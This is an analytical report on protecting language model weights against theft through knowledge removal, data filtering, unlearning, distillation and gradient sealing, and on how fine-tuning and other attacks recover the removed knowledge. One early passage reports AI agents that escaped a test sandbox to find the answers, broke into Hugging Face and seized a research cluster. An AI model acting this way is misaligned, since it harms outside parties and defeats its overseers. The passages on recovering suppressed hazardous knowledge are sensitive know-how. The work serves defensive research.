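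People outside the company can also use versions with fewer safeguards. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation turned off system-level safeguards to measure the full abilities of American closed models, according to their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Anthropic gives versions with reduced safeguards to companies that test hacking ability and to some early customers. It has asked organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to commit to security practices, as its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains. The same post describes wider monitoring of how Anthropic's own staff use its models. This monitoring takes place offline, so it can help identify a culprit but can't block an answer. The post also describes new controls, but these are meant to stop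 employees from accidentally running agents with weak safeguards.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking an internal test of hacking ability escaped their isolated environment to look for the answers and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals on hacking requests and turned off its production classifiers to measure the models' full abilities (OpenAI, 2026). No employee intended the attack, but it provides rare evidence of how well a company monitors its less guarded models. On 27 June, monitoring software raised an alert about agents in the same type of test, and on-call staff advised that the run need not stop. The agents compromised Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, but OpenAI did not detect the suspicious activity that led it to them until 19 July. In its technical report, OpenAI concluded that the safeguards on its public service would have identified the behaviour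 as unsafe.

The table compares what remains of each safeguard after a secret theft, after a public leak, and when an insider uses the model on the company's machines.

| Safeguard | Stolen weights | Public leak | Insider use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account and identity checks | Gone | Gone | Remain, though vetting of contractors may be weak |
| Prompt and answer classifiers | Gone | Gone | Often off for testing and research |
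| Monitoring and bans | Gone | Gone | Remain if the company logs internal use |
| Repairing or withdrawing the model | Gone | Gone | Remains |
| Refusal training | Remains until the thief undoes it | Remains until one person undoes it and shares the result | Missing from helpful-only versions |
| Knowledge removal | Remains until the thief restores the knowledge | Remains until one person restores the knowledge and shares the result | Remains only if the insider can't reach a full version |

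After a public leak, unlike a secret theft, skilled people can modify the model and share it with everyone else. An amateur who could not remove a leaked model's refusals can download a version without them. Somebody with the necessary texts could also restore removed knowledge by training the leaked model on them, then post the result. Removal would protect against amateurs only until that happened.

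### Every copy has to lack the knowledge

A thief needs only one copy of a model that contains the dangerous knowledge. Removing that knowledge therefore works as insurance only if every copy a thief could reach lacks it, including copies the developer never meant to release.

Helpful-only models are the obvious worry because they don't refuse requests. Whether they have the dangerous knowledge depends on when the developer removed it. If the developer filtered the pretraining data, every version trained from that starting point lacks the knowledge, including helpful-only ones. If the developer used unlearning at the end of training, any version that branched off earlier still has it. So do earlier checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals during training, and a thief who found one would not need to restore the knowledge. Filtering therefore covers versions of the model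 that late unlearning misses, regardless of how well it resists fine-tuning.

Developers can find it hard to keep track of their own copies of a model. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI tried to shut down the family of research models responsible for most of the attack. By 23 July it reported that it had stopped all work with them and locked down their weights. Six days later, it found and shut down another checkpoint from the same family, which had been running with little traffic. OpenAI had missed it even though the company was responding to an emergency with help from outside investigators. An unused file from an old experiment would be even easier to miss.

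Earlier models cause a similar problem. A developer that began filtering its training data today would still have last year's unfiltered models, and might still be selling access to them. A thief could take one of those instead, even though it was less capable. The insurance would reach its full value only when the developer had deleted the old models or they had become too weak to matter.

Versions for approved customers raise a harder question because those customers may need the knowledge. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, so anyone who stole Fable would also have stolen Mythos. The two products differ in the safeguards around the weights, which the thief would leave behind. The weights contain a good deal of knowledge about virology. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on a test of practical virology questions on which experts averaged 0.221, and Anthropic assumes as a precaution that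 the model could significantly help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. If Anthropic removed this knowledge from Fable as insurance against theft, it would have to maintain two sets of weights and still protect the full set while verified biologists used it.

Keeping the full model entirely in-house would narrow access further. But if a company filtered the model it sells and kept an unfiltered one for its own research, the unfiltered one would be the better target, especially if it was also more capable, as in-house models can be. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, Anthropic's most capable model overall in July 2026 was "Model 2", which only its staff could use. Anthropic described it as slightly ahead of Mythos 5. That comparison concerns general ability and does not mean that Anthropic had filtered one model more than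 the other.

Moving the risk to an in-house model can still reduce it. A model that serves millions of customers needs many copies on machines connected to the internet, but a research model can run on a few isolated ones. In an invented example, thieves have a 5% chance of copying weights from the customer-facing machines and an independent 1% chance of copying them from the research machines. If both hold the full model, the chance of it being stolen is about 6%. If only the research machines do, the chance falls to 1%. The benefit would be smaller if the thieves responded by concentrating on the research machines, and it could disappear if those machines were poorly defended, which they may well be. On 19 July OpenAI's agents gained administrator control of a computing cluster within the company's research infrastructure.

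### Is removal the only safeguard that survives theft?

Removing dangerous knowledge can still work after a theft, when the usual safeguards no longer do. Encryption can too, by making a stolen file useless to anyone who lacks the key. OpenAI encrypted the research model after the Hugging Face incident and restricted researchers' access to it. But with ordinary encryption, a processor needs the decrypted weights to run the model, so an intruder who controls the machine while the model is running may be able to copy them from memory. An intruder who steals the key can decrypt the file elsewhere.

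A developer could go further by binding the weights to particular chips. Each approved processor would hold a secret key that it never revealed and would decrypt the weights only inside itself, so a stolen copy would not run on a thief's processors. This would protect all of the model's abilities, whereas removal protects only the subjects that the developer chose to remove. But it would depend on the chips withstanding attackers with laboratories and time, and on nobody leaving an unprotected copy elsewhere. It would also not stop an insider from using the model on the approved machines. If the binding failed, removal would still limit what the thief gained.

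Another possibility is to control the computing power a thief would need. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) lists two such measures against people who strip safeguards by fine-tuning: verified logs of training runs, and caps on computing for unverified work. These might catch a large training run on rented processors. They would do little to stop someone removing a model's refusals, since a cap low enough to block $9 of computing would also block much ordinary work. A government with its own data centres could ignore both measures.

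Running a frontier model takes a lot of hardware. A model with 2.8 trillion weights takes up 5.6 terabytes at two bytes per weight, so it would need 70 processors with 80 gigabytes each to hold it in memory. Compressed to half a byte per weight, as operators often do with some loss of quality, it would still need 18. Almost no one could run that at home, but a group could rent the processors. At an assumed $3 an hour each, 18 would cost $54 an hour. *Guardrails Under Test* calls size "a logistics barrier rather than a safety property", because one host in a permissive country could offer a stripped model to anyone with an account. After a public leak, the hardware requirement would delay amateurs until such a host appeared, but it would hardly delay a state.

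A developer could also train a model to mislead anyone who strips its refusals. Young describes a defence that accepts the loss of refusals but makes the model answer most hazardous requests with false information. *Fool's Gold* (2026) takes a similar approach, on the premise that the defender can change how the model produces content even if someone removes its refusals. Like removing dangerous knowledge, this changes the weights themselves, so a stolen copy keeps the safeguard. An amateur may not realise that the answers are wrong, but an expert could check them, and the true information might still be recoverable from the weights.

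Some safeguards don't depend on AI companies. Firms that make DNA to order can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and refuse to fill it. They can still do this after a model is stolen, and screening also applies to people who learned their biology from textbooks. But a capable model might help someone evade it. Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5.1 could design DNA fragments that would escape screening and still assemble into a dangerous virus. The model met all five of the test's criteria for one of ten pathogens. Anthropic doubts that success on this test means a design would work in a laboratory, and it plans to stop using the test. But it concludes that its models can evade some screening criteria, though not reliably. Removing the relevant knowledge from the weights could therefore make a stolen model less useful for evading DNA screening.

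## Removing knowledge after training

A developer that filters its data finds out how well the filter worked only after pretraining, whereas unlearning starts from a finished model and needs little further training. In *Composable Interventions for Language Models* (2024), the best setting for unlearning hazardous knowledge from Llama 3 8B used 250 batches of text. Unlearning also requires less data sorting, because filtering involves a decision about every document in the pretraining set. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Lee, Foote and colleagues labelled less than 0.01% of their pretraining data.

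A developer can also use unlearning on a hazard discovered late. If testers find a month before release that a model knows too much about some pathogen, the developer can apply unlearning to that subject, test again and adjust. Unlearning also works on older models still on sale. Li and colleagues suggest using it to remove hazardous knowledge that customers restore by fine-tuning a closed model through the developer's service.

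### How RMU works

Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) needs one collection of hazardous text and one of harmless text. A language model processes text in a stack of layers. Each layer turns every token into a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. RMU changes the activations at one chosen layer, in these steps:

1. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the original model for reference.
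2. The developer draws a random direction, *u*, which is a list of numbers as long as the activations and scaled to length 1. According to *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025), each number comes from between 0 and 1 before scaling. Multiplying *u* by a constant, *c*, gives a fixed target.
3. The model reads hazardous text, and the program measures how far its activations are from the target.
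4. The model reads harmless text, and the program measures how far its activations have moved from those of the frozen copy.
5. The program adjusts the weights in a few layers to reduce both distances, then repeats the process with more text.

*Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) writes the quantity to be reduced as a sum of two parts, which in slightly simpler notation is:

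$$L = \lVert h(x_{\text{hazardous}}) - c\,u \rVert^2 + \beta\,\lVert h(x_{\text{harmless}}) - h_0(x_{\text{harmless}}) \rVert^2$$

Here *h* is the activations of the model in training, *h*₀ those of the frozen copy, and β the weight given to preserving harmless text. With β at 1,000, the value that worked best for Llama 3 8B, letting harmless activations drift by a distance of 0.1 adds as much to the loss as leaving hazardous ones about 3.2 away from the target. The training therefore scrambles the activations for hazardous text while barely changing the rest. The later layers receive much the same meaningless signal for any hazardous passage, so they can't build an answer from it.

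RMU is hard to tune. Most of the settings tried in *Composable Interventions for Language Models* either left the model unaffected or significantly damaged it. A variant called Adaptive RMU sets the length of the target from the size of the original activations, so the developer doesn't have to guess a fixed value. The choice of text also matters. Lee and colleagues had trouble with the standard biology collections and suspected that the hazardous and harmless texts differed in so many irrelevant ways that a model could learn to tell them apart without learning which knowledge to suppress. They had another model turn both collections into questions and answers so that the main remaining difference was the hazard.

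The formula only rewards redirecting the activations so that they become useless, and a model can do that without erasing a fact from its weights. The training may also leave many layers unchanged. Lee and colleagues adjusted layers 5 to 11 of a 14-layer model, so anything stored in the other layers remained.

### Circuit breaking and tamper-resistant training

Circuit breaking also works on activations. It pushes the activations on harmful text until they are roughly at right angles to their original direction, rather than toward a fixed random target, and holds those on harmless text in place. Its inventors designed it against jailbreaks. If a prompt gets the model to begin a harmful answer, the altered activations should turn the rest into nonsense. A thief can skip the jailbreak and train the model until the original directions return.

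Tamper-resistant training (TAR) tries to make removed knowledge harder to recover through fine-tuning. The developer simulates an attack by copying the model, fine-tuning the copy on hazardous text and measuring how much knowledge comes back. The developer then changes the original weights so that the same attack would recover less, and repeats this with other simulated attacks. The resulting model may resist only attacks that resemble the simulated ones. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) notes that TAR is vulnerable to parameter-efficient fine-tuning, in which the attacker trains a small number of weights instead of all of them. This method is popular because it costs little, so a thief might well try it first.

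Another defence, RepNoise, adds noise to the model's internal activity on harmful text. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned the defended model with a wide range of learning rates (how far each training step moves the weights) and recovered as much accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the undefended model. In Lee and colleagues' tests, RepNoise resisted some attacks but was much weaker against one that shrank all the weights by 5%, added a little noise and then retrained the model. A thief can keep trying attacks on the stolen copy until one works, because the developer had to choose its defence before the theft.

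### Why a low test score doesn't establish removal

Lee and colleagues showed with small models that a model can retain knowledge even when it behaves perfectly after unlearning. They trained one model on English and Korean and another on English alone, then fine-tuned the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs on text in both languages until the two behaved almost identically. But when they trained both models on Korean, the bilingual one learned it much faster. A new network, trained from random weights to copy the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model.

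Under Deeb and Roger's strict definition, a fact has been removed only if the model's weights and the fact have zero mutual information, which means that knowing the weights doesn't help in guessing the fact. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If a model has truly lost that fact, its weights after unlearning should be the same as if the year had been 1949, apart from chance variation in training.

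Nobody can check directly whether unlearning removes facts from a model's weights or only suppresses them, so Deeb and Roger devised a test. They took sets of facts that don't help in guessing one another, divided each set into five groups of 157, and unlearned all five from Llama 3 8B. They then fine-tuned the model on four groups, 628 facts in all, and tested it on the fifth. Training on the four groups couldn't teach the model the fifth, so if its accuracy on the fifth rose, those facts must still have been in the weights after unlearning, and the fine-tuning had only undone their suppression.

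The tests covered RMU and two other methods. One, gradient difference, trains the model to predict the unwanted text badly and harmless text well, and the other trains it on wrong answers. For facts learned in pretraining, every unlearned model reached at least 88% of the original model's accuracy after both had the same fine-tuning. That percentage slightly overstates how much knowledge survived, because guessing gets 25% right on a four-choice test. If the original model scored 70%, an unlearned model at 88% of that would score 61.6%, which is 81% of the original's margin over guessing.

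Stronger unlearning didn't solve the problem. Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU until the model's accuracy on material it was supposed to keep fell to 25%, and fine-tuning still restored much of the supposedly unlearned knowledge. They also ran the test on the RMU model that Li and colleagues had released and recovered most of the lost accuracy.

Unlearning did appear to work on one dataset, a list of invented people with random birthdays that Deeb and Roger had taught the model by fine-tuning. They first reported that these facts came back too, but a reviewer found that some names appeared twice with different birthdays, so they corrected the list and reran the experiment. Models treated with gradient difference or wrong answers then recovered less than 35% of the original accuracy. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached 31.2% after the same fine-tuning, so very little of the knowledge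 can have been left. RMU failed here too, and most of the accuracy came back.

Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes only shallow changes that later training can easily reverse, though they tested just one dataset of fine-tuned facts. If they are right, experiments that teach a model invented facts and then unlearn them will make unlearning look more effective than it is. A commercial model learns most of its biology in pretraining, and unlearning worked least well on knowledge learned at that stage.

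The test can miss hidden knowledge. If a method hid each fact by a separate mechanism, uncovering some facts wouldn't expose the others. Deeb and Roger tested this by teaching birthdays to the first half of a model's layers, then unlearning some of them by changing only the second half. This guaranteed that the facts were still present. Unlearning cut accuracy from 98% to 35%, and fine-tuning quickly brought it back to 83%. The test also needs separate facts, so it can't easily measure whether a model has lost a skill such as troubleshooting an experiment.

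Other researchers had already reached a similar conclusion. Deeb and Roger cite earlier work, including a study by Łucki and colleagues, which found that current unlearning methods fail against attacks that would not work if the knowledge had been removed. Łucki and colleagues attacked unlearned models with small amounts of fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger also cite people who used handwritten jailbreaks to get hazardous answers from an RMU model that had resisted many automated ones. A thief with an RMU model might therefore get some of the knowledge back without any training. Casper and colleagues cite experiments, including later work by Che and colleagues, in which fine-tuning and other changes to the weights brought out harmful abilities.

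### Distilling the unlearned model into a new one

The Korean experiment suggests a remedy. If a network that starts from random weights can learn an unlearned model's behaviour without its hidden knowledge, the developer can train such a network and keep it in place of the unlearned model. Lee and colleagues call this "Unlearn-and-Distill". The developer makes the finished model unlearn the hazardous subject, then uses it as a teacher. The new network, the student, learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token in ordinary pretraining text. Because those probabilities contain nothing useful on the hazardous subject, the student can learn little about it from them.

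Training a student from scratch costs about as much as pretraining did in these experiments. Lee and colleagues therefore developed a cheaper version, UNDO, which damages the unlearned model and then repairs it by distillation. The damaged weights are:

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

*N* is random noise, β (unrelated to the one in RMU) sets its scale, and α sets how much of the old model to discard. At α = 0, nothing changes. With α and β both at 1, the student starts from random weights. A higher α destroys more of the hidden knowledge, but repairing the rest of the model then takes more training.

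Lee and colleagues attacked each model by fine-tuning it for 500 steps on the removed subject, using about 8 million tokens for Korean and 2 million for multiplication and division. They tried ten learning rates and used the result that was best for the attacker. At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted the attack as well as training from scratch on perfectly filtered data did, with 60 to 80% as much compute. UNDO still needed roughly 30% as much compute to achieve about half of the extra resistance that filtering provides. Even perfect filtering gave limited protection in arithmetic, where a model that had never seen multiplication or division reached about 50% accuracy under the attack.

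The models had only 100 to 300 million weights, and the subjects were unusually easy to separate. English text contains little Korean, but much of ordinary biology is relevant to dangerous biology. The quality of the first unlearning step also matters. RMU did poorly on arithmetic. After it was applied, the teacher scored 62% on the addition and subtraction it was meant to keep and 6.8% on the arithmetic it was meant to forget. With a method that trains the model to be maximally uncertain on unwanted text, the scores were 80% and 1.3%. The RMU teacher's student relearned faster than the other teacher's student, but still more slowly than the RMU teacher itself.

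The results were weaker on hazardous knowledge. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with about 2 billion weights, and attacked it in seven ways, varying the text, question format and learning rate. It resisted relearning better than the same model with unlearning alone, but lost nearly 5 points on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge. Other methods offered a similar trade-off between resistance and usefulness. An α of 0.6 had worked well in the small models, but when they raised Gemma's α from 0.25 to 0.6, the repaired model scored 25% on MMLU, no better than guessing.

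They blame a lack of training. They repaired Gemma with 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of what Google had used to train it, whereas the Korean experiment needed about 35% of the pretraining text at α = 0.6. The same share for Gemma would be 700 billion tokens, more than 2,000 times what they used. A large developer could afford that, so their explanation is plausible, but no one has yet run the experiment to test it. Developers already distil large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run, and they could add an unlearning step before distillation at little extra cost.

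### Gradient sealing

A newer method tries to make the weights hard to retrain. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a single step of a thief's fine-tuning. The thief's text produces a gradient, which shows how to change each weight to predict that text better. The more this change points in a direction that raises the model's hazardous score, the more the score rises. A model can have a low score and still respond strongly to such a step, which is why fine-tuning undoes ordinary unlearning.

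The method uses the gates inside a model's layers, small functions that let a signal through or hold it back. During training, the gradient passing through a gate is multiplied by the gate's slope. For the type of gate in Llama and Qwen models, the slope is 0.5 when the input is zero, about −0.03 at −5 and about −0.0004 at −10. If a gate's input is far below zero, almost no gradient gets through, so the weights behind it hardly change.

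The developer first fine-tunes a disposable copy on hazardous text to see which gates open as it learns. The developer then returns to the original weights and trains them to push those gates' inputs below a chosen negative threshold while suppressing hazardous answers and keeping ordinary performance. In one model that Li, Wang and colleagues examined, this reduced the average slope of the chosen gates by about 24% on the developer's hazardous text and 23% on text the developer hadn't used. About three-quarters of the slope remained, so "sealing" is too strong a word.

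The test on hazardous knowledge compared versions of Zephyr-7B, each treated with a different method. Each version was then attacked with up to 150 updates on hazardous documents that the defender had not seen. The table gives accuracy on WMDP after 125 updates, where lower is better for the defender. Two of the rival defences combine unlearning with techniques meant to make its effects more stable under later training.

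| Defence | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.4% | 43.8% |
| RMU | 34.8% | 32.5% |
| RepNoise | 35.7% | 35.0% |
| Sharpness-aware unlearning (NPO+SAM) | 38.5% | 35.6% |
| Invariance-based unlearning (ILU) | 40.0% | 33.1% |
| Gradient sealing | 34.1% | 30.2% |

Gradient sealing had the lowest scores, but in biology it beat plain RMU by less than a point, and RMU did slightly better on the other two biology measures that Li, Wang and colleagues report. More surprisingly, RMU's score stayed far below the undefended model's, even though Deeb and Roger had recovered most of the lost accuracy from an RMU version of the same base model. The most likely reason is that this attack was weaker. It used one learning rate and trained on documents, while Deeb and Roger tried six learning rates and trained on questions in the same format as the test. Because RMU withstood this attack,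 the comparison is a poor test of whether gradient sealing is better.

The main comparisons also cover only fine-tuning that adjusts all the weights, not the parameter-efficient kind that defeated TAR. They don't include a thief who knows the method and attacks the gates directly, for instance by shrinking the weights that feed them so that the gates' inputs move back towards zero.

A second set of tests examined whether the defence could stop a model from learning facts it had never known, such as details about fictional authors. With Qwen3.5-9B, the largest model tested, the defence made no useful difference when the attacker trained on different questions from the developer's. After five passes through the attacker's data, the score for reproducing the answers was 92.9% with the defence and 90.9% without it. The defence cut the score to 45.1% when both sides used the same questions, but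 a developer can't count on a thief choosing the same texts. The defence often worked better on smaller models when the questions differed.

### How long a thief would be delayed

RMU and similar methods would barely delay a thief who can fine-tune a model. Deeb and Roger's attack trained the model on 628 questions, six times each. At an assumed 100 tokens a question, that is less than 400,000 tokens, which a modern data-centre processor could perhaps get through in a few minutes for a model of the size they attacked. A full recovery can take more. Shilov and colleagues needed 13 million tokens for their small RMU model. A frontier model would take more computing, but the thief already needs enough processors to run it.

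The thief also wouldn't need to know the dangerous facts already. In Deeb and Roger's test, training on some of the facts brought back others that the attacker hadn't supplied. An amateur with a leaked RMU model could in principle do the same with a few hundred related questions, some of them from public tests. Circuit breaking has the same weakness because it too redirects activations without erasing facts. TAR might delay a thief who tried only the attacks its developer had simulated, but a different fine-tuning method could remove that delay.

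The strongest evidence for a longer delay is for distillation after unlearning. In the small models, it resisted 8 million tokens of training about as well as filtering did, so a thief would have had to find texts on the subject and teach it to the model almost from scratch. Distillation would cost the developer more than half as much as another pretraining run, and there is much less evidence that it works for hazardous biology in a larger model. The biology results give no good reason to expect a longer delay from gradient sealing than from RMU.

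A developer that used distillation would also have to delete the original model and the unlearned teacher, or guard them more closely than the student, because both still contain the knowledge.

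## Keeping knowledge out during training

A developer that filters its training data never makes a model with the unwanted knowledge, so there is no original version to delete or guard. But the developer has to decide what to leave out before training starts, and find that material among hundreds of millions of documents. *Deep Ignorance*, a study by O'Brien and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, is the most detailed public account of how to do this.

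### How the Deep Ignorance filter works

The filter begins with a fast word search of every document. A slower classifier can then review the documents that the search flags. To choose the search words, O'Brien and colleagues used 24,453 biology papers that Li and colleagues had collected when they created WMDP-Bio, including the papers on which the test questions were based.

1. Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, read 15,231 of the papers and listed scientific terms that rarely appear in ordinary text.
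2. The same model checked whether each term, taken alone, was relevant to biological risk.
3. The researchers discarded terms that were too common in general biology. They kept 6,178, ranging from "filoviruses" (the family that includes Ebola) to "bioinformatics".
4. A program searched every training document and flagged those that contained at least two of the terms.
5. In the full version, the classifier read the flagged documents and put back those it considered harmless.

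To build the classifier, the researchers fine-tuned ModernBERT, a small language model suited to sorting text, on about 198,000 labelled documents. Most of the expert-labelled examples were scientific papers. Hazardous knowledge can also appear in a lecture or a news story, so they had another model rewrite some papers as lectures, exams and articles, and added ordinary web pages.

The word search takes almost no computation, and the classifier runs only on the documents the search flags. The full pipeline, including building the classifier, used 0.83% as much computation as training the model. This share could be smaller for a frontier model, because training a larger model takes more computation per document, while filtering takes the same amount.

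The "strong" filter deletes every document the search flags, without using the classifier. It removed about 34.5 million of the 410 million pretraining documents (8.42%) and 9.36% of the documents in a shorter final stage of training. The "weak" filter removes the same pretraining documents, but in the final stage it deletes a flagged document only if the classifier flags it too. It removed 4.96% of the documents in that stage.

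Most of what the strong filter deleted was probably harmless. Llama found the target knowledge in only 11% of about 75,000 web pages that the search had flagged. The classifier gave a similar result. It would have removed 0.94% of the pretraining data, a ninth of what the strong filter removed, if it had been set to delete only documents it rated more likely than not to be hazardous. O'Brien and colleagues chose to delete too much so that they would miss as little hazardous material as possible.

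How much they missed is harder to establish. The word search caught 98% of the hazardous documents in a test set, but it had already flagged every web page in that set. The test therefore couldn't reveal hazardous web pages with fewer than two of the listed terms.

### What the filtered models knew

The better test of a filter is what a model knows after training on the filtered data. O'Brien and colleagues trained each of their 6.9-billion-weight models on 550 billion tokens, repeating a little of the remaining text to replace what they had deleted. Training one model took about five days on 128 data-centre processors.

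WMDP-Bio was a flawed measure of what the models knew. Always picking the longest answer scores 46%, and three other models answered 405 of the 1,273 questions correctly without seeing the question. The researchers therefore made two stricter versions. One leaves out those 405 questions. The other, a "cloze" test, measures the probability the model assigns to each of the four answers separately and counts the most probable one as its choice, so guessing still scores 25%.

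| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio, all questions | 52.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
| WMDP-Bio, without guessable questions | 43.2% | 34.7% | 33.9% |
| WMDP-Bio, cloze | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of MMLU and three other general tests | 56.0% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

The strong filter reduced the model's score on the cloze test to chance. On multiple-choice questions, excluding the guessable ones, it removed only about half of the model's margin over chance. Some of the remaining margin may come from eliminating implausible options, which a model can do without knowing the biology. When the researchers trained the unfiltered and weakly filtered models on nearly 100,000 other multiple-choice items, both gained about two points, so unfamiliarity with the test format doesn't explain the lower scores after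 filtering.

General ability hardly changed. The weak filter's higher average comes mostly from one test, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage, so it is not good evidence that filtering improves the model.

The unfiltered model had little specialist knowledge. The researchers stopped training once it passed 50% on the public test, and it scored only 11 points above chance on the cloze version. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model of similar size that had far more training, scored 72.4% on the full test. These results show that filtering can keep a modest amount of specialist knowledge out of a model with modest abilities. They don't show whether filtering would work as well in a frontier model, which can infer more from the text that remains.

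### The fine-tuning attack

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the models what the filter had removed from their training data. They fine-tuned each model on two passes through the 24,453 hazardous papers, totaling 305 million tokens and up to 10,000 steps. Two of the four runs changed all the weights, and the other two used a parameter-efficient method. The attack took about 17 hours on two processors.

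For comparison, they applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model. This method scrambles the model's activations on hazardous text. They tested it alone and combined with training that disturbs the activations to bring out unwanted behaviour. Before the attack, circuit breaking and filtering worked about equally well, with circuit breaking giving lower scores on the multiple-choice test and filtering giving lower scores on the cloze test.

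In the attack, the filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with the best safeguards added after training. The study plots accuracy during the attack but does not print the final values, so its ranking of the defences is more reliable than any estimate of the exact gaps between them. The attack was also longer than those in the earlier work that O'Brien and colleagues reviewed. The longest of those ran for 3,000 steps with one example at a time, while O'Brien and colleagues used 16 at a time.

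In a second experiment, which is at least as relevant to theft, the researchers fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biological weapons. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores didn't change. A thief would therefore have to find relevant texts to teach a filtered model the knowledge. With a model protected only by circuit breaking, the thief could recover the knowledge without any such texts, and might even do so by accident while adapting the model for something else.

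The attack used text as good as an attacker could hope for, since it included the papers the test questions came from. But like the attack on gradient sealing, it was narrower than Deeb and Roger's, with a single learning rate and no questions in the format of the test. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that other attacks would probably extract more knowledge from their models. Their result is best read as showing that this much fine-tuning wasn't enough, but it doesn't show how much would be.

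The filtered models did badly against one kind of tampering. Someone who holds the weights can leave them unchanged and alter the activations while the model reads a question. O'Brien and colleagues tuned such alterations on 32 questions and raised the filtered models' multiple-choice scores by a surprising amount. The same attack failed on the cloze test, so the researchers suspect that it made the models better at guessing between options and did not uncover hidden knowledge of biology.

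Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it more resistant to this attack and to prompts that include 16 worked examples. Filtering can't stop a model from using hazardous passages supplied in the prompt, but adding circuit breaking made the model worse at using them. A developer has good reason to use both methods to guard against misuse by its customers. Adding circuit breaking probably helps less against thieves, who could try to remove it first by fine-tuning the model on harmless text.

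O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching a filtered model falsehoods. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the hazardous papers with errors, subtle in one version and glaring in another, and mixed the results into the last stage of training. This slightly slowed relearning on the multiple-choice test, but it often raised the models' scores on other measures, perhaps because text that merely sounded like biology helped them guess. The researchers concluded that adding the false papers was no better than filtering alone.

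### Anthropic's experiment

Chen and colleagues filtered for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together, and their main difficulty was choosing a filter. They compared several, including a search for named substances and other telltale terms, a small language model fine-tuned to recognise harmful text, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions. They had no labelled documents for testing the filters, so they had Claude write harmful ones by answering questions from WMDP and harmless ones by answering ordinary science questions.

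Sonnet did best on these documents, with an F1 score of 0.96. (F1 combines the share of harmful documents that a filter catches with the share of flagged documents that are harmful, and 1 is perfect.) The small model scored 0.94 and needed little enough compute to scan the whole pretraining set. Chen and colleagues combined the two in a two-step filter, but a model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on hazardous questions than one trained on unfiltered data. They suggest that real web pages differed too much from Claude's samples, and they settled on the small model alone.

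Their main result, a 33% reduction in hazardous knowledge, is easy to misread. The fall from 33.7% to 30.8% on WMDP is a third only of the accuracy above the 25% that guessing gives on four-option questions:

$$\frac{33.7-30.8}{33.7-25}=\frac{2.9}{8.7}\approx 33\%$$

The fall would be only 9% as a share of the whole 33.7%. Subtracting the effect of guessing is the right way to measure lost knowledge, but it makes the result sensitive to small errors. The post gives a margin of 0.4 points either way on each score, and within those margins the reduction could be anywhere from 25% to 41%.

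The same calculation gives a 47% reduction for O'Brien and colleagues' strong filter on the multiple-choice questions that other models couldn't guess. The comparison is loose because the models, subjects and questions differ, but the result fits the difference in approach. Chen and colleagues chose a threshold at which they found no significant loss on any harmless test. With more aggressive thresholds, performance in ordinary chemistry and biology fell first. Their experiment didn't include a fine-tuning attack, so it gives little evidence of how well the filtering would hold up if the model were stolen.

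### Filtering tokens instead of documents

When only one paragraph of a document is hazardous, deleting the whole document wastes harmless text, but keeping it leaves the hazardous paragraph in the training data. Even short passages can teach a model a surprising amount. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up basic French from English web pages that quoted a few French phrases. For this reason, Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, remove individual tokens and keep the rest of the document.

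They tried two ways of doing this. In "loss masking", the model reads the unwanted tokens as context but isn't trained to predict them. "Removal" also replaces the tokens with a blank placeholder, so the model never reads them. This leaves gaps in the text but prevents the model from learning about the subject indirectly.

Rathi and Radford tried to keep medical knowledge out of their models while preserving other knowledge, including biology. They chose medicine because the models were too small to show any dangerous ability. Since they couldn't label every token by hand, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into thousands of separate features, many of which correspond to a recognisable topic. They found about 600 medical features in a Google model and labelled a token medical if it strongly activated at least two of them, then extended the label to related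 neighbouring tokens. They trained a small classifier on these labels and used it to label the full pretraining set.

They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights and measured how well each predicted medical articles. They then divided the computation used to train each filtered model by their estimate of what an unfiltered model would have needed to predict the articles equally well, and called this ratio the compute slowdown. For the 1.8-billion-weight models, it was about 30 with document filtering and more than 7,000 with token removal. The model trained with token removal therefore predicted medical articles only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than a seven-thousandth of the computation.

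The slowdown grew with the size of the model. In these experiments, a model's prediction error fell roughly as a power of the computation spent on training, and on medical text the power was smaller for filtered models. Suppose the error of an unfiltered model falls as $C^{-a}$ and that of a filtered one as $C^{-b}$, with *b* smaller than *a* and both curves starting from the same point. The slowdown is then

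$$\text{slowdown}=C^{\,1-b/a}$$

where *C* is computation measured in multiples of that starting amount. If *b* were half of *a*, a hundred times as much computation would produce ten times the slowdown. This simplified version shows why a filter can become more effective as models grow, even though some medical text gets past it.

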